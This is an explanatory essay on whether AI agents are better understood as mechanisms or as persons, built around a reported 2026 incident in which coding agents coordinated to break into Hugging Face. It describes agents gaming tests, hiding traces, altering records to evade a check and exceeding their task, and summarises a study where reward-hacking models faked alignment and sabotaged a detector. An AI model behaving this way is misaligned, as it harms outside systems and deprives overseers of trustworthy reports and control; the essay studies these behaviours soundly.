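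The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also direct attention to the people who build and run the machine, though they don't write about marbles or plots. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and argues that this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea of AI as an agent that determines its own future. They say that thinking of it as a humanlike intelligence is neither accurate at present nor useful for understanding its effects on society, though they leave open whether it might help an individual user to think of a particular system as an intern or a tutor. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean harmless or dull. In *A guide to understanding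 AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that it doesn't mean predictable either.

The incidents of 2026 changed some of Kapoor and Narayanan's views. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they admit that they had paid too little attention to risks that arise while a company is still developing and testing a model, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They had also underestimated how quickly AI could improve at particular skills, such as hacking, because they had made too little of how uneven its abilities are. They think their view has otherwise held up, because the agents' misbehaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces. They argue that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, but that more capable agents will stay controllable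 only if further investment and research come in time.

### Leibniz's mill

Some people go further and conclude from the marble machine that an AI system can't have goals, because it is only parts pushing other parts. The philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz made a famous argument of this kind in section 17 of the *Monadology* (1714). He imagined a machine that could think and perceive, enlarged until a visitor could walk in, as into a mill. In the translation given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Leibniz’s Philosophy of Mind*, the visitor would find "only parts pushing one another" and nothing that explained a perception. Leibniz concluded that perception must belong to a simple substance, one without parts, and not to a machine.

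Philosophers disagree about how the argument works. Lodge surveys three interpretations in *Leibniz’s Mill Argument Against Mechanical Materialism Revisited* and partly defends one. If the argument is just that the visitor sees no perception and so there is none, the same reasoning leads to the false conclusion that a giant adding machine doesn't add, because a visitor inside it would see only wheels turning other wheels.

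A defender of Leibniz can reply that perception is a special case. Understanding the wheels of an adding machine is enough to understand how it adds, but a complete description of a machine's wheels might still leave us wondering why it felt anything. This reply has some force for feelings but much less for goals, if having a goal means reaching the same end by different means when circumstances change. Moving parts can explain that ability, as they do in some marble toys.

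### How marbles count

Aaronson's *The Power of the Digi-Comp II* describes a wooden computer from the 1960s that runs on balls. The balls roll down from the top one at a time and hit small levers called toggles. A toggle that points left sends the ball left, and the ball's weight flips the toggle, so the next ball to reach it goes right. Each toggle therefore stores one bit, a 0 or 1, and a ball's path depends on the balls that came before it.

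Three toggles in a column make a counter. Left (L) stands for 0 and right (R) for 1, and the toggles are worth 1, 2 and 4 from top to bottom. A ball that goes left drops out at the bottom of the machine, while a ball that goes right falls onto the next toggle.

| Ball | Toggles before | Path of the ball | Toggles after | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | L L L | left at the first toggle | R L L | 1 |
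| 2 | R L L | right, then left at the second | L R L | 2 |
| 3 | L R L | left at the first toggle | R R L | 3 |
| 4 | R R L | right, right, then left at the third | L L R | 4 |

The fourth ball returns the first two toggles to zero and sets the third to one, like carrying a digit in addition. The three toggles together record how many balls have passed, even though no single toggle holds the count and every ball just rolls downhill. The eighth ball resets all three toggles to zero. Twenty toggles could count to 1,048,575, and other arrangements can add, multiply, sort and do long division, although very slowly.

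The text an AI agent builds up as it works is the counterpart of the marble machine's toggles. Training fixes the network before the run begins, but the text keeps changing, so the same instruction can lead to a different action later in the run. A fixed layout therefore doesn't imply rigid behaviour.

### From counting to any computation

Aaronson wanted to know whether balls and toggles could carry out every computation, given enough of them. The Digi-Comp II probably can't, though proving this would require settling a mathematical question that was open when he wrote. General computation needs a way for one signal to set off many others, but in this machine small changes stay small. If somebody removes one ball from the top, one exit receives one fewer ball and the others receive the same number. In an AI agent's text, by contrast, a single "perhaps" can redirect everything that follows.

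The physicist David Deutsch objected that a small change can have large effects in the counter. When ten toggles all point right, one more ball flips all ten. Aaronson replied that this is a kind of amplification, but the toggles stand in a line, so a builder can't send the ten results to wherever they are needed in the machine. He suggested placing extra balls on ledges, where a passing ball would knock them loose. One ball would become two, then four, then eight, much as an electronic amplifier makes a small signal larger. With that addition, the machine could do the work of any electronic logic circuit.

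Turing Tumble, a toy that went on sale in 2018, has small metal marbles that run down a sloping board through plastic ramps, crossovers and switches. Pitt (2021), in *Turing Tumble is Turing-Complete*, proved that with an endlessly long board and an unlimited supply of pieces, the toy could perform any computation that a known computer can. The proof shows how to use the toy's parts to build a Turing machine, an imaginary device that can perform all of those computations by reading and writing symbols on an endless tape according to a finite list of rules.

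A marble flips any switch it reads, which would corrupt the memory. The solution is to join several switches with a gear so that they turn together. The marble flips the whole set at the first switch, flips it back at a second, and then leaves on the left if the stored value was 0 or on the right if it was 1. The toy sold in shops can't perform every computation because its board is limited, but every real computer has the same limitation.

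A language model produces text through an enormous number of multiplications and additions, which a large enough marble board could also perform. Given the same input and the same random choices, the board would produce the same text, and if it were connected to the same software tools, it would issue the same commands, though far more slowly. It would also have the same goals, if any, as the electronic version, where a goal means an end that a system reaches by varied means. Calling the system "only marbles" describes its material, which does not determine how it works.

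Adrian de Wynter made the same point in *If LLMs Have Human-Like Attributes, Then So Does Age of Empires II* (2026) by building and training a very simple neural network inside the 1999 strategy game. The game's goats served as the parts of the logic gates (Hawking, 2026, *Frustrated Microsoft Researcher Uses Goats in 'Age of Empires II'*). De Wynter noted that LEGO or the Greater Boston area could be used instead of the game. He expects people to find a model's humanlike qualities less convincing once they can see goats producing the answers, even if the answers are identical.

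According to the subtitle of 404 Media's *If AI Is Sentient Then So Is ‘Age of Empires II’*, the paper's purpose was to show that "we anthropomorphise too readily". The result is just as much a problem for people who deny humanlike qualities too readily. Someone who attributes goals to a system when it runs on chips, but not when it runs on goats, is judging the chips and goats and learns nothing about the system. De Wynter argues neither for nor against humanlike qualities, and asks researchers to state in advance what they would measure.

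### What the marbles leave open

Defenders of the marble comparison can fairly reply that marbles able to carry out any computation could run a program that pursues a goal, but could equally run a calendar. The proof shows that a machine made of marbles can have goals, but it doesn't establish whether today's AI systems do. Answering that requires examining a particular layout.

Pitt notes that the type of switch used in the Digi-Comp also appears in Dr. Nim, a 1960s toy that plays a game against a person. In one version of the game, the players take turns removing one, two or three marbles from a row of twelve, and whoever takes the last marble wins. The player who goes second can always win by making each pair of turns add up to four. Dr. Nim's switches keep track of the total, so the toy releases three marbles after its opponent takes one, and one marble after its opponent takes three.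 Dr. Nim therefore changes its moves to reach the same result. The counter in the table has much the same parts but doesn't adjust to reach a particular result, so if a ball goes missing, it counts one fewer.

Few people would say that Dr. Nim wants to win, and its ability is very narrow. It can respond to three possible moves, but it can do nothing if the player holds back the marbles. This narrowness comes from the toy's layout, and another layout could cope with more. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) makes a related point about current systems, treating "LLMs think like humans" and "LLMs do not understand anything" as opposite errors. By its account, today's LLMs can apply what they have learned to new cases and reason in several steps, but they lack a body, continuous learning and the stable internal state that humanlike understanding would need. These are claims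 about how the models are organised, so researchers can test them by experiment but not by finding out what the machine is made of.

### Tracks that nobody laid by hand

Another weakness of the comparison is that the advice to study the tracks is harder to apply to a trained network. The owner of a Digi-Comp can read its manual and learn what each switch is for, because a person put it there for a reason. A trained network is more like a board with billions of adjustable pegs that start in random positions. An automatic procedure drops in a marble whose correct tray is known. If the marble lands elsewhere, the procedure nudges each peg slightly in the direction that would have brought the marble closer. After a huge number of drops, most marbles land correctly, though nobody decided where any of the pegs should go. An engineer can measure every peg exactly, but the measurements don't show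 what each peg does. Researchers can work out what some groups of pegs do, but they are still far from understanding the whole board.

Even a complete plan of a marble machine may not be enough to predict its result. Aaronson showed that one can calculate the final state of a Digi-Comp without following every ball. After a million balls, a counter with twenty toggles shows a million in binary. But no such shortcut works for every machine that can carry out any computation. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can tell for every program whether it will ever stop, so no method can tell for every layout of an endless Turing Tumble whether a marble will ever reach a given tray. A layout can therefore determine a marble's path completely and still leave people with no general way to find out the result except to let the marble roll. Turing's proof doesn't show that any particular AI agent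 is unpredictable.

Salvaggio can reply that people chose the training data, the rewards and the test conditions, even if they did not place the pegs. The marble view is most useful here. In July, OpenAI could have closed the gap in its shared service, left the safeguards on or removed the impossible tasks without understanding any of the pegs, because all of these were tracks that people had laid by hand and could move.

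A trained network is harder to repair than a marble machine. The owner of a Digi-Comp can correct a wrong answer by resetting one switch. An engineer who wants an agent to stop evading checks may train it further on examples of checks, which changes a great many weights at once. The engineer then has to find out whether the agent has stopped evading checks in general or only the kind in the examples.

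## The view that AI is better compared to a person or an organisation

When a company finds that an employee has faked an expense claim, it usually checks the time sheets too, even with no evidence that they are false, because people who cheat in one place often cheat in others. Some writers think engineers should reason in the same way about an AI agent that has evaded a check. They only have to show that terms made for people and organisations predict an agent's behaviour better than terms made for stones or marbles. They don't have to believe that the agent feels anything.

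### The argument from prediction

The advice is older than the July incident. In March 2024, the management professor Ethan Mollick wrote that working with AI is easiest "if you think of it like an alien person" (quoted in Willison, 2025). He added that this was a metaphor, since the systems of the time had no consciousness or emotions.

In September 2026 the software engineer Sean Goedecke argued for this advice. He accepts that the attack on Hugging Face can be explained either by the agents deciding to work together to reach their goals or by training having conditioned an algorithm to take certain actions. He prefers the first explanation because it covers more of what happened. Some agents persuaded others to sacrifice their own chances, and some worked on problems that could help only the group. Some planned while others carried out the plans, and a few argued or refused. Groups of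 people do all of these things, so comparing the agents to people explains the behaviour without further assumptions, while comparing them to steel balls requires a new theory for each action.

The agent that wrote "Sacrifice rational" illustrates the difference. On the mechanical account, the other agents' appeals entered its text and made that continuation likely. This is probably true, but the account would have fitted just as well if the agent had refused. The human description is easier to prove wrong, because it implies that an agent is more likely to give in when the appeals come from others who share its goal, and that fewer agents would sacrifice themselves if nobody asked them to.

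Goedecke also points to past predictions. He traces the idea of coordinated, self-sacrificing AI agents to a 2009 LessWrong post. People who regarded language models as "stochastic parrots", programs that string likely words together without understanding, were still mocking the idea of working agents in April 2025. He concedes that this comparison is partly unfair, because someone can underestimate what agents will be able to do and still be right that they are nothing like people. His explanation of the July incident, like Salvaggio's, came after the event.

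Comparing the agents to people also draws attention to something they did not do. *Fragments* (Fowler, 2026) cites a conversation between the journalist Ezra Klein and Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board. Klein observed that the agents never asked anyone at OpenAI whether they were allowed to coordinate on a message board, and Toner added that they never even told anyone there about it. If 1,200 employees had found such a board, somebody would probably have told a manager.

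A defender of the comparison can reply that people also keep quiet when they know they are breaking the rules. But if telling a manager and keeping quiet both count as human behaviour, comparing the agent to a person doesn't help predict which it will do. The comparison is useful only when it specifies what sort of person the agent is supposed to resemble and what position that person is in.

### What a company wants

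The best-known kind of "human-like" thing that Goedecke discusses is an organisation. People find it useful to say that Amazon "wants" or "is afraid of" something, even if no individual at Amazon feels that way.

Suppose a supermarket opens across the road from an older one. A supplier assumes the older shop wants to keep its customers and predicts that it will cut its prices. The prediction doesn't depend on the feelings of the manager who sets the prices. If that manager leaves, the next one will have the same sales targets and will probably make the same cuts. The shop's goal lies in how its targets, budgets and staff work together.

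Goedecke gives the example of the chess program Stockfish, which has no staff. As with Dennett's chess computer, it still helps to say that Stockfish is trying to protect its king. This answers a possible objection to comparing AI agents to companies, which is that a company gets its goals from the people inside it and AI agents have no such people. A shop's manager, for instance, may not care about the shop but does care about keeping the job.

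Unlike a chess program, the July agents worked together, so a company is a better comparison for the division between planners and executors, and for the way the board's work continued when one agent took over from another. The comparison fits loyalty less well. A company's employees have different histories and different reasons to refuse, but most of the July agents were runs of a single model, so an appeal that worked on one was likely to work on the rest. This may partly explain why more than nine in ten of the agents already on the board joined the attack, when few companies could persuade that share of their employees to take part in a crime.

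### How much of the person to carry over

Cheung's *Anthropomorphize AI, but first learn what ‘AI wants’ means* distinguishes weak anthropomorphism, which uses human words to predict what an agent will do, from strong anthropomorphism, which treats the agent as human in every respect. The strong form can lead to opposite mistakes. One is to reason that an agent won't go to great lengths for a stupid test because no human would. The July agents showed that this is wrong, since they spent days trying to pass a test. The other is to reason that an agent can't "want" anything because it isn't human, which rejects the word without asking what the speaker meant by it.

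Cheung notes that "want" first meant to lack something, then to need it, as when a motor wants a tune-up, and only in the eighteenth century to desire it. Even now, people say that a cat scratching at the door wants to come in, without first working out what the cat feels. For AI, Cheung adopts the mathematician Timothy Gowers's definition of wants as "outward behaviour that it is reasonable to think of as fulfilling aims", where the aims result from training.

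Gowers uses this definition in an estimate of the risk that AI will cause human extinction, which Cheung writes as a product of three probabilities:

P(doom) = P(W) × P(K | W) × P(A | K, W)

Here W stands for AI having wants, K for those wants including human deaths, and A for AI having the means to cause those deaths. The upright line means "given that". Gowers puts P(W) at "basically 100%". Someone can agree with that and still think the danger is small. If the other two probabilities are 5 and 10 per cent, the product is 0.5 per cent, but if both are 50 per cent, it is 25 per cent. For anyone who accepts that AI systems have wants in Gowers's sense, the estimated risk of extinction therefore depends almost entirely on the other two probabilities.

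The philosopher Raphaël Millière took a middle position of this kind in a thread on the July incident, accepting talk of beliefs and goals where it compresses an agent's behaviour but rejecting "civilizations" and "death" as storytelling. A description compresses behaviour when it replaces a long account with a few words and still allows the same predictions. "The agents believed in a second check" does this because it connects several kinds of evasion that would otherwise seem odd and unrelated.

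"The agent died" is no shorter than "the run ended", and it also suggests that agents dread the end of a run and will fight to prevent it. That might be true of some AI systems, but it needs evidence. "Civilization" is harder to dismiss because the later agents did inherit something from the earlier ones, as Patel said. But "they reused the notes" conveys this without implying laws, cities or a culture.

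### Many stories for the same events

In *How to control an agent swarm*, Rohit Krishnan (2026) says he used to be unsympathetic to describing AI in human terms but now thinks it a good way to convey what agents can and can't do. He opens with a short story about a prisoner whose unseen masters have set him an impossible task, then points out that the same facts would fit many other stories. The agents could be ants following traces left by other ants, students who discover that they can reach the examiner, or slaves rebelling against their owner. They could also be like Prince Myshkin, the trusting hero of Dostoevsky's *The Idiot*, whom in Krishnan's telling anyone can talk into anything. The agents seem malicious, clever or righteous depending on the story.

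Krishnan's own, plainer explanation is that the agents ran without guardrails, were gullible towards one another, and looked for unapproved but unpenalised ways to get the reward. "Gullible" is still a word for people, but it is useful here because it implies that a message from one agent can easily redirect another, without requiring the prisoner's despair.

He also reports that when OpenAI added the instructions and surrounding program that ChatGPT normally runs with, the models' tendency to break into systems outside their task fell by a factor of more than 100. Krishnan remarks that we can't tell from this whether the agents "still wanted to". It does suggest that their conduct depended heavily on the setting. We would hesitate to judge the character of a person whose behaviour changed that much for the same reason.

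A single incident can't be used to decide between Krishnan's stories, because each was written to fit it. An experiment that changes one thing and keeps the rest the same is a better test of them.

### An experiment on models that learned to cheat

Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published such an experiment in November 2025, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Reward hacking means getting the reward in training without doing the task as intended. The researchers tested whether a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks would also misbehave in ways unrelated to programming tests.

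They began with a model that had been through only the first stage of training, on a large body of text. They then trained it on more text, including documents that described ways to cheat on programming tasks. One trick was to end the program early with a false signal that all the tests had passed. Next they trained the model by reinforcement learning on real programming tasks from Anthropic's own training, choosing tasks on which such tricks worked, and the model learned to cheat.

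They then tested the model for behaviour they had never rewarded, such as deceiving people and cooperating with fictional attackers. Misbehaviour rose sharply on all of these tests when the model learned to cheat. When they asked the model about its goals, in half of its responses its reasoning involved pretending to share its developers' values while hiding other aims. They also asked it to help write a program for the research project itself that would detect reward hacking. It tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time, and its detectors were 65 per cent as effective as those of a comparison model.

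Ordinary safety training made the model behave well in conversations that resembled the training, but the model still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

In the most revealing part of the experiment, MacDiarmid and colleagues told the model during reinforcement learning that cheating was acceptable, for example because it would help them to understand their tasks better. The model still cheated on more than 99 per cent of the tasks, but its misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75 to 90 per cent. That would reduce a rate of 12 per cent to between about 1 and 3 per cent. Telling the model that its only job was to make the tests pass worked nearly as well.

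These results make sense if one thinks of the model as a person with a character. Someone who cheats on a test and gets away with it may go on to lie about it, and then to obstruct the people who might find out. But a person can use the same tricks and remain honest if their employer has asked for help finding holes in the test.

A simple mechanical account explains much less of this behaviour. Axios quotes Catalini's view that the July agents had no evil intent and were "solving the problem we repeatedly benchmaxxed them on", meaning that developers had trained them hard for high test scores. This explains why a model cheats on programming tasks if cheating scores well, but not why it would sabotage a detector, since nobody had rewarded it for that. It also doesn't explain why a sentence of permission made such a difference, since the model received rewards for the same tricks in both versions.

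A better mechanical account starts with the text that models learn from, in which people who cheat against the rules often deceive others as well, while people who cheat with permission usually don't. Training that makes forbidden cheating more likely may therefore also strengthen whatever in the network produces the other habits of such people. A sentence of permission connects the cheating with different, more harmless text. This account can predict both results. But to use it, an engineer has to ask what else someone who cheats would do and whether permission would change that, which are questions about human character.

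MacDiarmid and colleagues supplied the documents about cheating and picked tasks that were easy to cheat on, so their figures don't show how often this happens in ordinary training. They also called the spread of misbehaviour surprising, which suggests that the character-based prediction looks more obvious now than it did beforehand. The result about permission is better evidence, because they changed what the cheating meant while the model went on cheating.

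### Weatherby's charge of reification

Leif Weatherby, a scholar of language and technology, rejects the question of whether AI is human-like. According to Robots for the Rest of Us, his book *Language Machines* argues that language models have no minds or intentions, and so prove that language requires neither. In *Reify This*, Weatherby, Shoemaker and Recht (2026) argue that people who see a character in such a model are making the mistake of reification, which means treating an abstraction as if it were a thing.

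Their main example is the history of intelligence testing, as the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould told it. Early psychologists noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. They used a statistical method, factor analysis, to summarise these correlations in a single number, then treated that number as a thing inside people that caused the scores. But the method will produce such a number from any data, including measurements of oak trees, boat speeds and cat whiskers.

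Weatherby and colleagues see the same error in the constitution that Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, which describes the character the company hopes Claude will have. They accuse Anthropic's researchers of "mistaking a probability distribution for a reasoning soul". They would presumably also object to concluding from MacDiarmid's experiment that the model had become dishonest. The model cheated, lied and sabotaged, but "dishonest" might only be a label for the fact that these behaviours occurred together.

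In their view, looking inside the model doesn't easily settle the matter. Anthropic's researchers found a pattern of internal activity that appeared whenever Claude processed text or images of the Golden Gate Bridge. When they held that pattern fixed, Claude said it was the bridge. Weatherby and colleagues call this example cherry-picked. The researchers had asked Claude itself to label the patterns, and later experiments of the same type produced some labels that made no sense. In one, a sentence about Homer and an epic journey was labelled "numeric values and related words". Wijk and colleagues faced a similar difficulty in August, when they relied on one of the models involved in the attack to summarise the agents' transcripts.

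The charge applies strongly to anyone who infers from a useful description that a model has a soul. It applies less to the argument from prediction, which doesn't require the character to be a thing. MacDiarmid and colleagues changed one feature of the training and found that several kinds of misbehaviour decreased together. This suggests that the misbehaviours had a common cause in the network, rather than merely being correlated, though it doesn't show what the cause was. Weatherby and colleagues themselves say that the constitution shapes the model's behaviour "in a deep way". If training a model on the description of a character makes it act more like that character, it is reasonable to use the description to predict the model's behaviour.

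### Seth's objections to human language

Seth warned that describing AI in human terms draws attention away from OpenAI's poor containment. Goedecke replies that if overenthusiastic OpenAI interns had hacked Hugging Face, nobody would need to prove that the interns had no minds before blaming OpenAI. This seems logically right, though readers absorbed in a story about the interns might still forget to ask who was supervising them.

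Seth also thought that such language leads people to misunderstand why the agents acted as they did, but that depends on which human words people use. Patel's suggestion that a few hours felt to the agents like a week of frustration could lead a reader to expect them to tire and give up. But a reader told only that the agents wanted to pass and believed there was a second check would make better predictions than a reader told that the agents followed their code, because they would have been following their code whatever they did.

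The weak form of anthropomorphism can in principle be defended against Seth's worry that human language encourages calls for AI rights. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, point out that psychologists separate agency, which includes planning and self-control, from experience, which includes pain and pleasure. Attributing agency to a system doesn't imply that it has experience or any welfare to protect. They suggest the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues goals with some independence but whose objectives depend on human design and use.

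Seth is right that the argument for predicting agents in human terms often comes with an argument for treating them more like people, even though a reader can accept one and reject the other. Goedecke's essay is an example. He says that wanting something doesn't require consciousness, and compares an agent to Hamlet, who wants justice although he is only words on a page. But he adds that it isn't obvious that AI systems lack consciousness, and one of his reasons for using human language in 2025 was that people should avoid the habit of treating human-like things purely as tools.

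### Would a model trained on human text look human anyway?

A language model learns from human writing, so its output will resemble human writing whatever process produces it. Sceptics conclude that the resemblance is not evidence of anything human behind the words. Freire and colleagues call the temptation to think otherwise "linguistic pareidolia", after the tendency to see faces in clouds. They cite a classic experiment in which people watched triangles and circles move and described pursuit, fear and escape. People who see fear in moving shapes will also see it in a machine that writes "OH MY GOD!"

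The agents' written reasoning is open to the same doubt. In an essay on the incident, Venkatesh Rao warns that an agent's monologue does not faithfully record the computation in its network, and that a system can act competently based on a story that badly misdescribes why it succeeds. Its success then makes the story look true to the agent and to the people studying it.

Goedecke replies that anyone who expects a parrot trained on human writing to act as humans would has "arrived at the human-like side without knowing it". This is a sound defence of using the comparison for prediction. A weather forecaster can use a pattern without knowing its cause, and if training on human text makes agents respond to pressure as people do, knowledge of people will help to forecast what agents do. But the resemblance is very weak evidence about an agent's inner life, because the training would have produced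 it whether or not the agent had one. The agents' actions are harder to explain as imitation of style, because an agent can copy an excited sentence from a novel but not the particular steps that get it into another company's systems.

In *AI agents are self-enacting storybooks of human culture* (2026), the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the political scientist Henry Farrell use the training text to explain where the human comparison breaks down. They compare a language model to the epic singers of Yugoslavia, whom the scholars Milman Parry and Albert Lord recorded in the 1930s. Those singers could perform for hours without memorising a fixed poem. They recombined stock characters, phrases and situations as they went, so every performance was different. A language model has a far larger stock, which includes mathematics and computer code as well as heroes, and software tools let it act out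 the story it is telling.

On this view an agent plays a role, and it can slip from one role into another. When a Claude model tried to blackmail people, Anthropic traced the behaviour to internet text that portrays AI as evil and eager to preserve itself. Shalizi and Farrell describe a similar slip in July. One agent had apparently stopped after realising it was taking part in an attack. It then saw a message from another agent that said "GO" and set a six-minute deadline, took this as authorisation, and rejoined. An employer can usually rely on an employee who has refused on principle to keep refusing, but an operator who relied on this agent's refusal would have been wrong within minutes.

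## Does it work around obstacles? Tests that separate a falling object from an agent

An operator who closes one of an AI agent's routes needs to know whether the agent will stop there or look for another way. William James's *The Principles of Psychology, Volume 1* (1918; first published 1890) describes a simple test for this. Iron filings fly straight towards a magnet, but if a card covers the magnet's poles, they press against the card forever instead of going round its edge. Romeo also heads straight for Juliet when nothing is in the way, but if there is a wall between them, he climbs it or finds another way round. James wrote that with the filings "the path is fixed", while with Romeo the end is fixed and the path can change.

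James drew the same contrast between bubbles and a frog. Bubbles rising through water get stuck under an upturned jar, although a short detour downwards would free them. A frog under the same jar swims down, finds the rim and gets out. Like Romeo, the frog will move away from its goal for a while if that helps it get there.

Persistence alone does not pass this test, because the filings are persistent too. Olson reports that OpenAI's investigation listed "extreme persistence on difficult tasks" among the causes of the July incident, but an agent in James's sense also has to try a different method when the first one fails.

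Some of James's own examples cast doubt on his view that the test reveals a mind. If an experimenter puts acid on a headless frog's right knee, the frog wipes it off with its right foot. If the experimenter amputates that foot, the frog will often use the left one. Some physiologists concluded that the frog's spinal cord acted for a purpose, but James also compared the regularity of such movements to a jumping-jack's. It is safer to use the test only for agency and leave open whether the spinal cord has a mind.

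### A wall on a grid

The small grid below shows the difference precisely. Each number is the height of a square, which is the number of steps from there to the goal if there were no wall. Moves can go up, down, left or right, but not through the wall.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | wall | 2 | 1 |
| B | 4 (start) | 3 | wall | 1 | 0 (goal) |
| C | 5 | 4 | wall | 2 | 1 |
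| D | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

A ball that follows the steepest descent rolls from B1 to B2 and stops there, because the wall blocks it on the right and B2's other three neighbours are all higher.

A planner with a map works outwards from the goal, counting how many steps each square needs with the wall in place. B2 is seven steps from the goal, not three. The planner therefore goes through B2, C2, D2, D3, D4, C4 and B4 to B5, which takes eight steps instead of four and includes a climb from height 3 to height 5. If somebody closes D3 and opens A3, the planner counts again and takes a six-step route across the top, while the ball remains at B2.

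The planner also goes "downhill" in the sense that each step takes it to a square with a lower count. But it recalculates the counts whenever the wall moves, while the ball can't change the surface it rolls on.

Water does better than the ball because a stream that reaches B2 fills the hollow until the surface rises to height 5, then spills through D2 and runs down to the goal. A single wall is therefore not enough to distinguish a river from an agent. A better test would make the lowest way out lead somewhere else, such as a salt lake with no outlet. The river would flow into the lake, while a planner trying to reach the sea would look for a different way out.

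### Three ways to make the test exact

Later writers have turned James's idea into definitions that apply to machines. In the 2020 essay *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint defines an optimising system as one that tends to move towards a small set of target states from anywhere in a larger set, which he calls the basin of attraction, even when disturbed along the way. On the grid, the target is B5. The ball is certain to reach it from nine of the seventeen open squares, and the planner reaches it from all seventeen.

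By this definition, a ball in a smooth valley is a weak optimising system because it still reaches the bottom after a push. A satellite is not one, since it stays in its new orbit after being knocked off course. A tree counts because it regrows after losing a branch, although no part of it contains a plan. Flint then adds a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom of the valley. If somebody puts up a barrier, the robot lifts the ball over it. The system can now withstand many more disturbances, but a tiny change to the robot's code could disable the robot or make it send the ball uphill.

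In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) compare two descriptions an observer could give of the same behaviour. One treats the system as a device that follows a rule for turning inputs into outputs, and the other treats it as an agent that pursues a goal. They start by treating the two descriptions as equally likely, then use Bayes' rule to raise the probability of whichever one makes the observed behaviour more likely.

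Suppose an observer watches a system at ten forks, where one turn leads past a wall and the correct side varies. An agent trying to get past the wall should choose correctly 90 per cent of the time, allowing for mistakes. A device that ignores the wall should be right half the time. If the system chooses correctly at all ten forks, the odds in favour of the agent description are:

(0.9 ÷ 0.5)^10 = 1.8^10 ≈ 357 to 1

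This is a probability of 99.7 per cent. One wrong turn in the ten would have reduced the odds to about 40 to 1. An observer who initially thought a device 1,000 times more likely would still favour it after ten correct turns, by nearly 3 to 1. The odds also depend on what kind of device the observer has in mind. If the gap in the wall lets in a draught, a device that turns towards the draught might also be right 90 per cent of the time, and the ten turns would then favour neither description.

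Orseau and colleagues tested their method on a triangle that moved around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The method favoured the agent description by about 940 to 1 when the triangle went straight to a balloon, and the device description by more than 250 million to 1 when it ran in circles for 25 steps. One triangle was still classified as an agent although it took 66 steps to reach a balloon when 36 would have been enough. The method classified a triangle that followed the walls as a device, because a rule about turning at walls predicts that path more easily than saying, as an onlooker might, that the triangle "wants to avoid walls".

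In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object that this method considers only what a system actually does. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, and somebody who saw only the result might think it was there to stop the water. Kenton and colleagues propose asking what would happen if the pipe were wider. The rock would stay as it was and let the water past. They define agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently.

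Their example is a mouse on the middle one of three icy squares. The mouse can set off left or right. It ends up on the side it chose 75 per cent of the time and slips to the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 90 per cent. Setting off to the right therefore gets the cheese with a probability of:

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

Suppose the ice changes so that the mouse slips to the wrong side 75 per cent of the time. Setting off to the right now succeeds only 30 per cent of the time, so a mouse that has learned about the ice will set off left to end up on the right. A clockwork mouse built to run right would still run right, though nobody could have told the two mice apart by watching them before the change.

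### Six systems and three answers

The table applies the definitions to the things people compare with AI, and to AI agents. The first question comes from Flint, the second from Orseau and colleagues, and the third from Kenton and colleagues.

| System | Does it reach the same result after a disturbance? | Does a goal predict it better than a simple rule? | Would it act differently if its actions had different effects? |
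|---|---|---|---|
| Boulder | Yes after a small push, no at a wall | No | No |
| River | Yes, even past some walls | No | No |
| Thermostat | Yes, within the heater's power | About equally well | No |
| Marble machine (a counter) | No, a missing ball leaves the count too low | No | No |
| Chess program | Yes, against weaker opponents | Yes | Only if somebody enters the new rules |
| Language-model agent | Often, but nobody knows the limits | Often | Often, if it can read about the change |

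The definitions classify a thermostat differently. It brings a room back to the same temperature after somebody opens a window, so it meets Flint's definition. Orseau and colleagues put it on the borderline, because the goal "keep the room at 20 degrees" is about as simple as the rule "if the room is colder than 20 degrees, turn on the heater". Kenton and colleagues imagine a heater that cools the room. The thermostat would keep switching it on as the room got colder, so the thermostat is not an agent by their definition. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the heater, so the thermostat and the process that created it together count as an agent.

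Dr. Nim, the marble toy that wins by adjusting to its opponent's moves, fails for the same reason. If the players agreed that whoever took the last marble lost, Dr. Nim would keep taking the last marble.

By this reasoning, Kenton and colleagues conclude that most systems trained by reinforcement learning are not agents once training has ended, because their behaviour no longer adapts when the effects of their actions change. A language model's weights are normally also fixed during use, but telling it about a change in the world can alter what it does next. Kenton and colleagues count humans as agents partly because they can easily be told about such changes. For the same reason, a language model should count as an agent whenever it uses this information to choose a better action, though each case needs testing.

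### What the July agents did at the wall

The incident resembled James's experiment, because some ExploitGym tasks had a permitted solution and others, like the magnet covered by a card, did not. By OpenAI's figures, a task from the 198 that no model had ever solved was about 47 times as likely to come up on the message board as one from the other 700. The agents seem to have left the permitted path mainly when it was blocked. But agents with hard tasks may also have run for longer, which would have given them more time to come across the board.

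A crowd can seem to adapt even if none of its members does. If 1,200 agents each try one fixed method, the group will try many methods and some may get through, much as floodwater passes through the gaps in a fence. We therefore have to test agents individually. Wijk and colleagues describe hundreds of agents that dropped other projects to join the attack on Hugging Face once a way in appeared. Single agents also changed their methods, starting with the task OpenAI had given them and looking for ways to cheat after concluding that it was impossible.

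The agents' choice of method also depended on what they believed about their own situation. Wijk and colleagues explain that agents that had seen the flag by improper means called themselves "poisoned", because they expected the second check to catch them. Agents that had not seen the flag needed only to make a future success look legitimate, but poisoned agents also had to hide that they had already seen it, so they were often especially interested in changing old records. Some agents warned newcomers not to look at the flag. We can predict these differences by describing the agents in terms of goals and beliefs, but not by attributing to them a general habit of attacking software.

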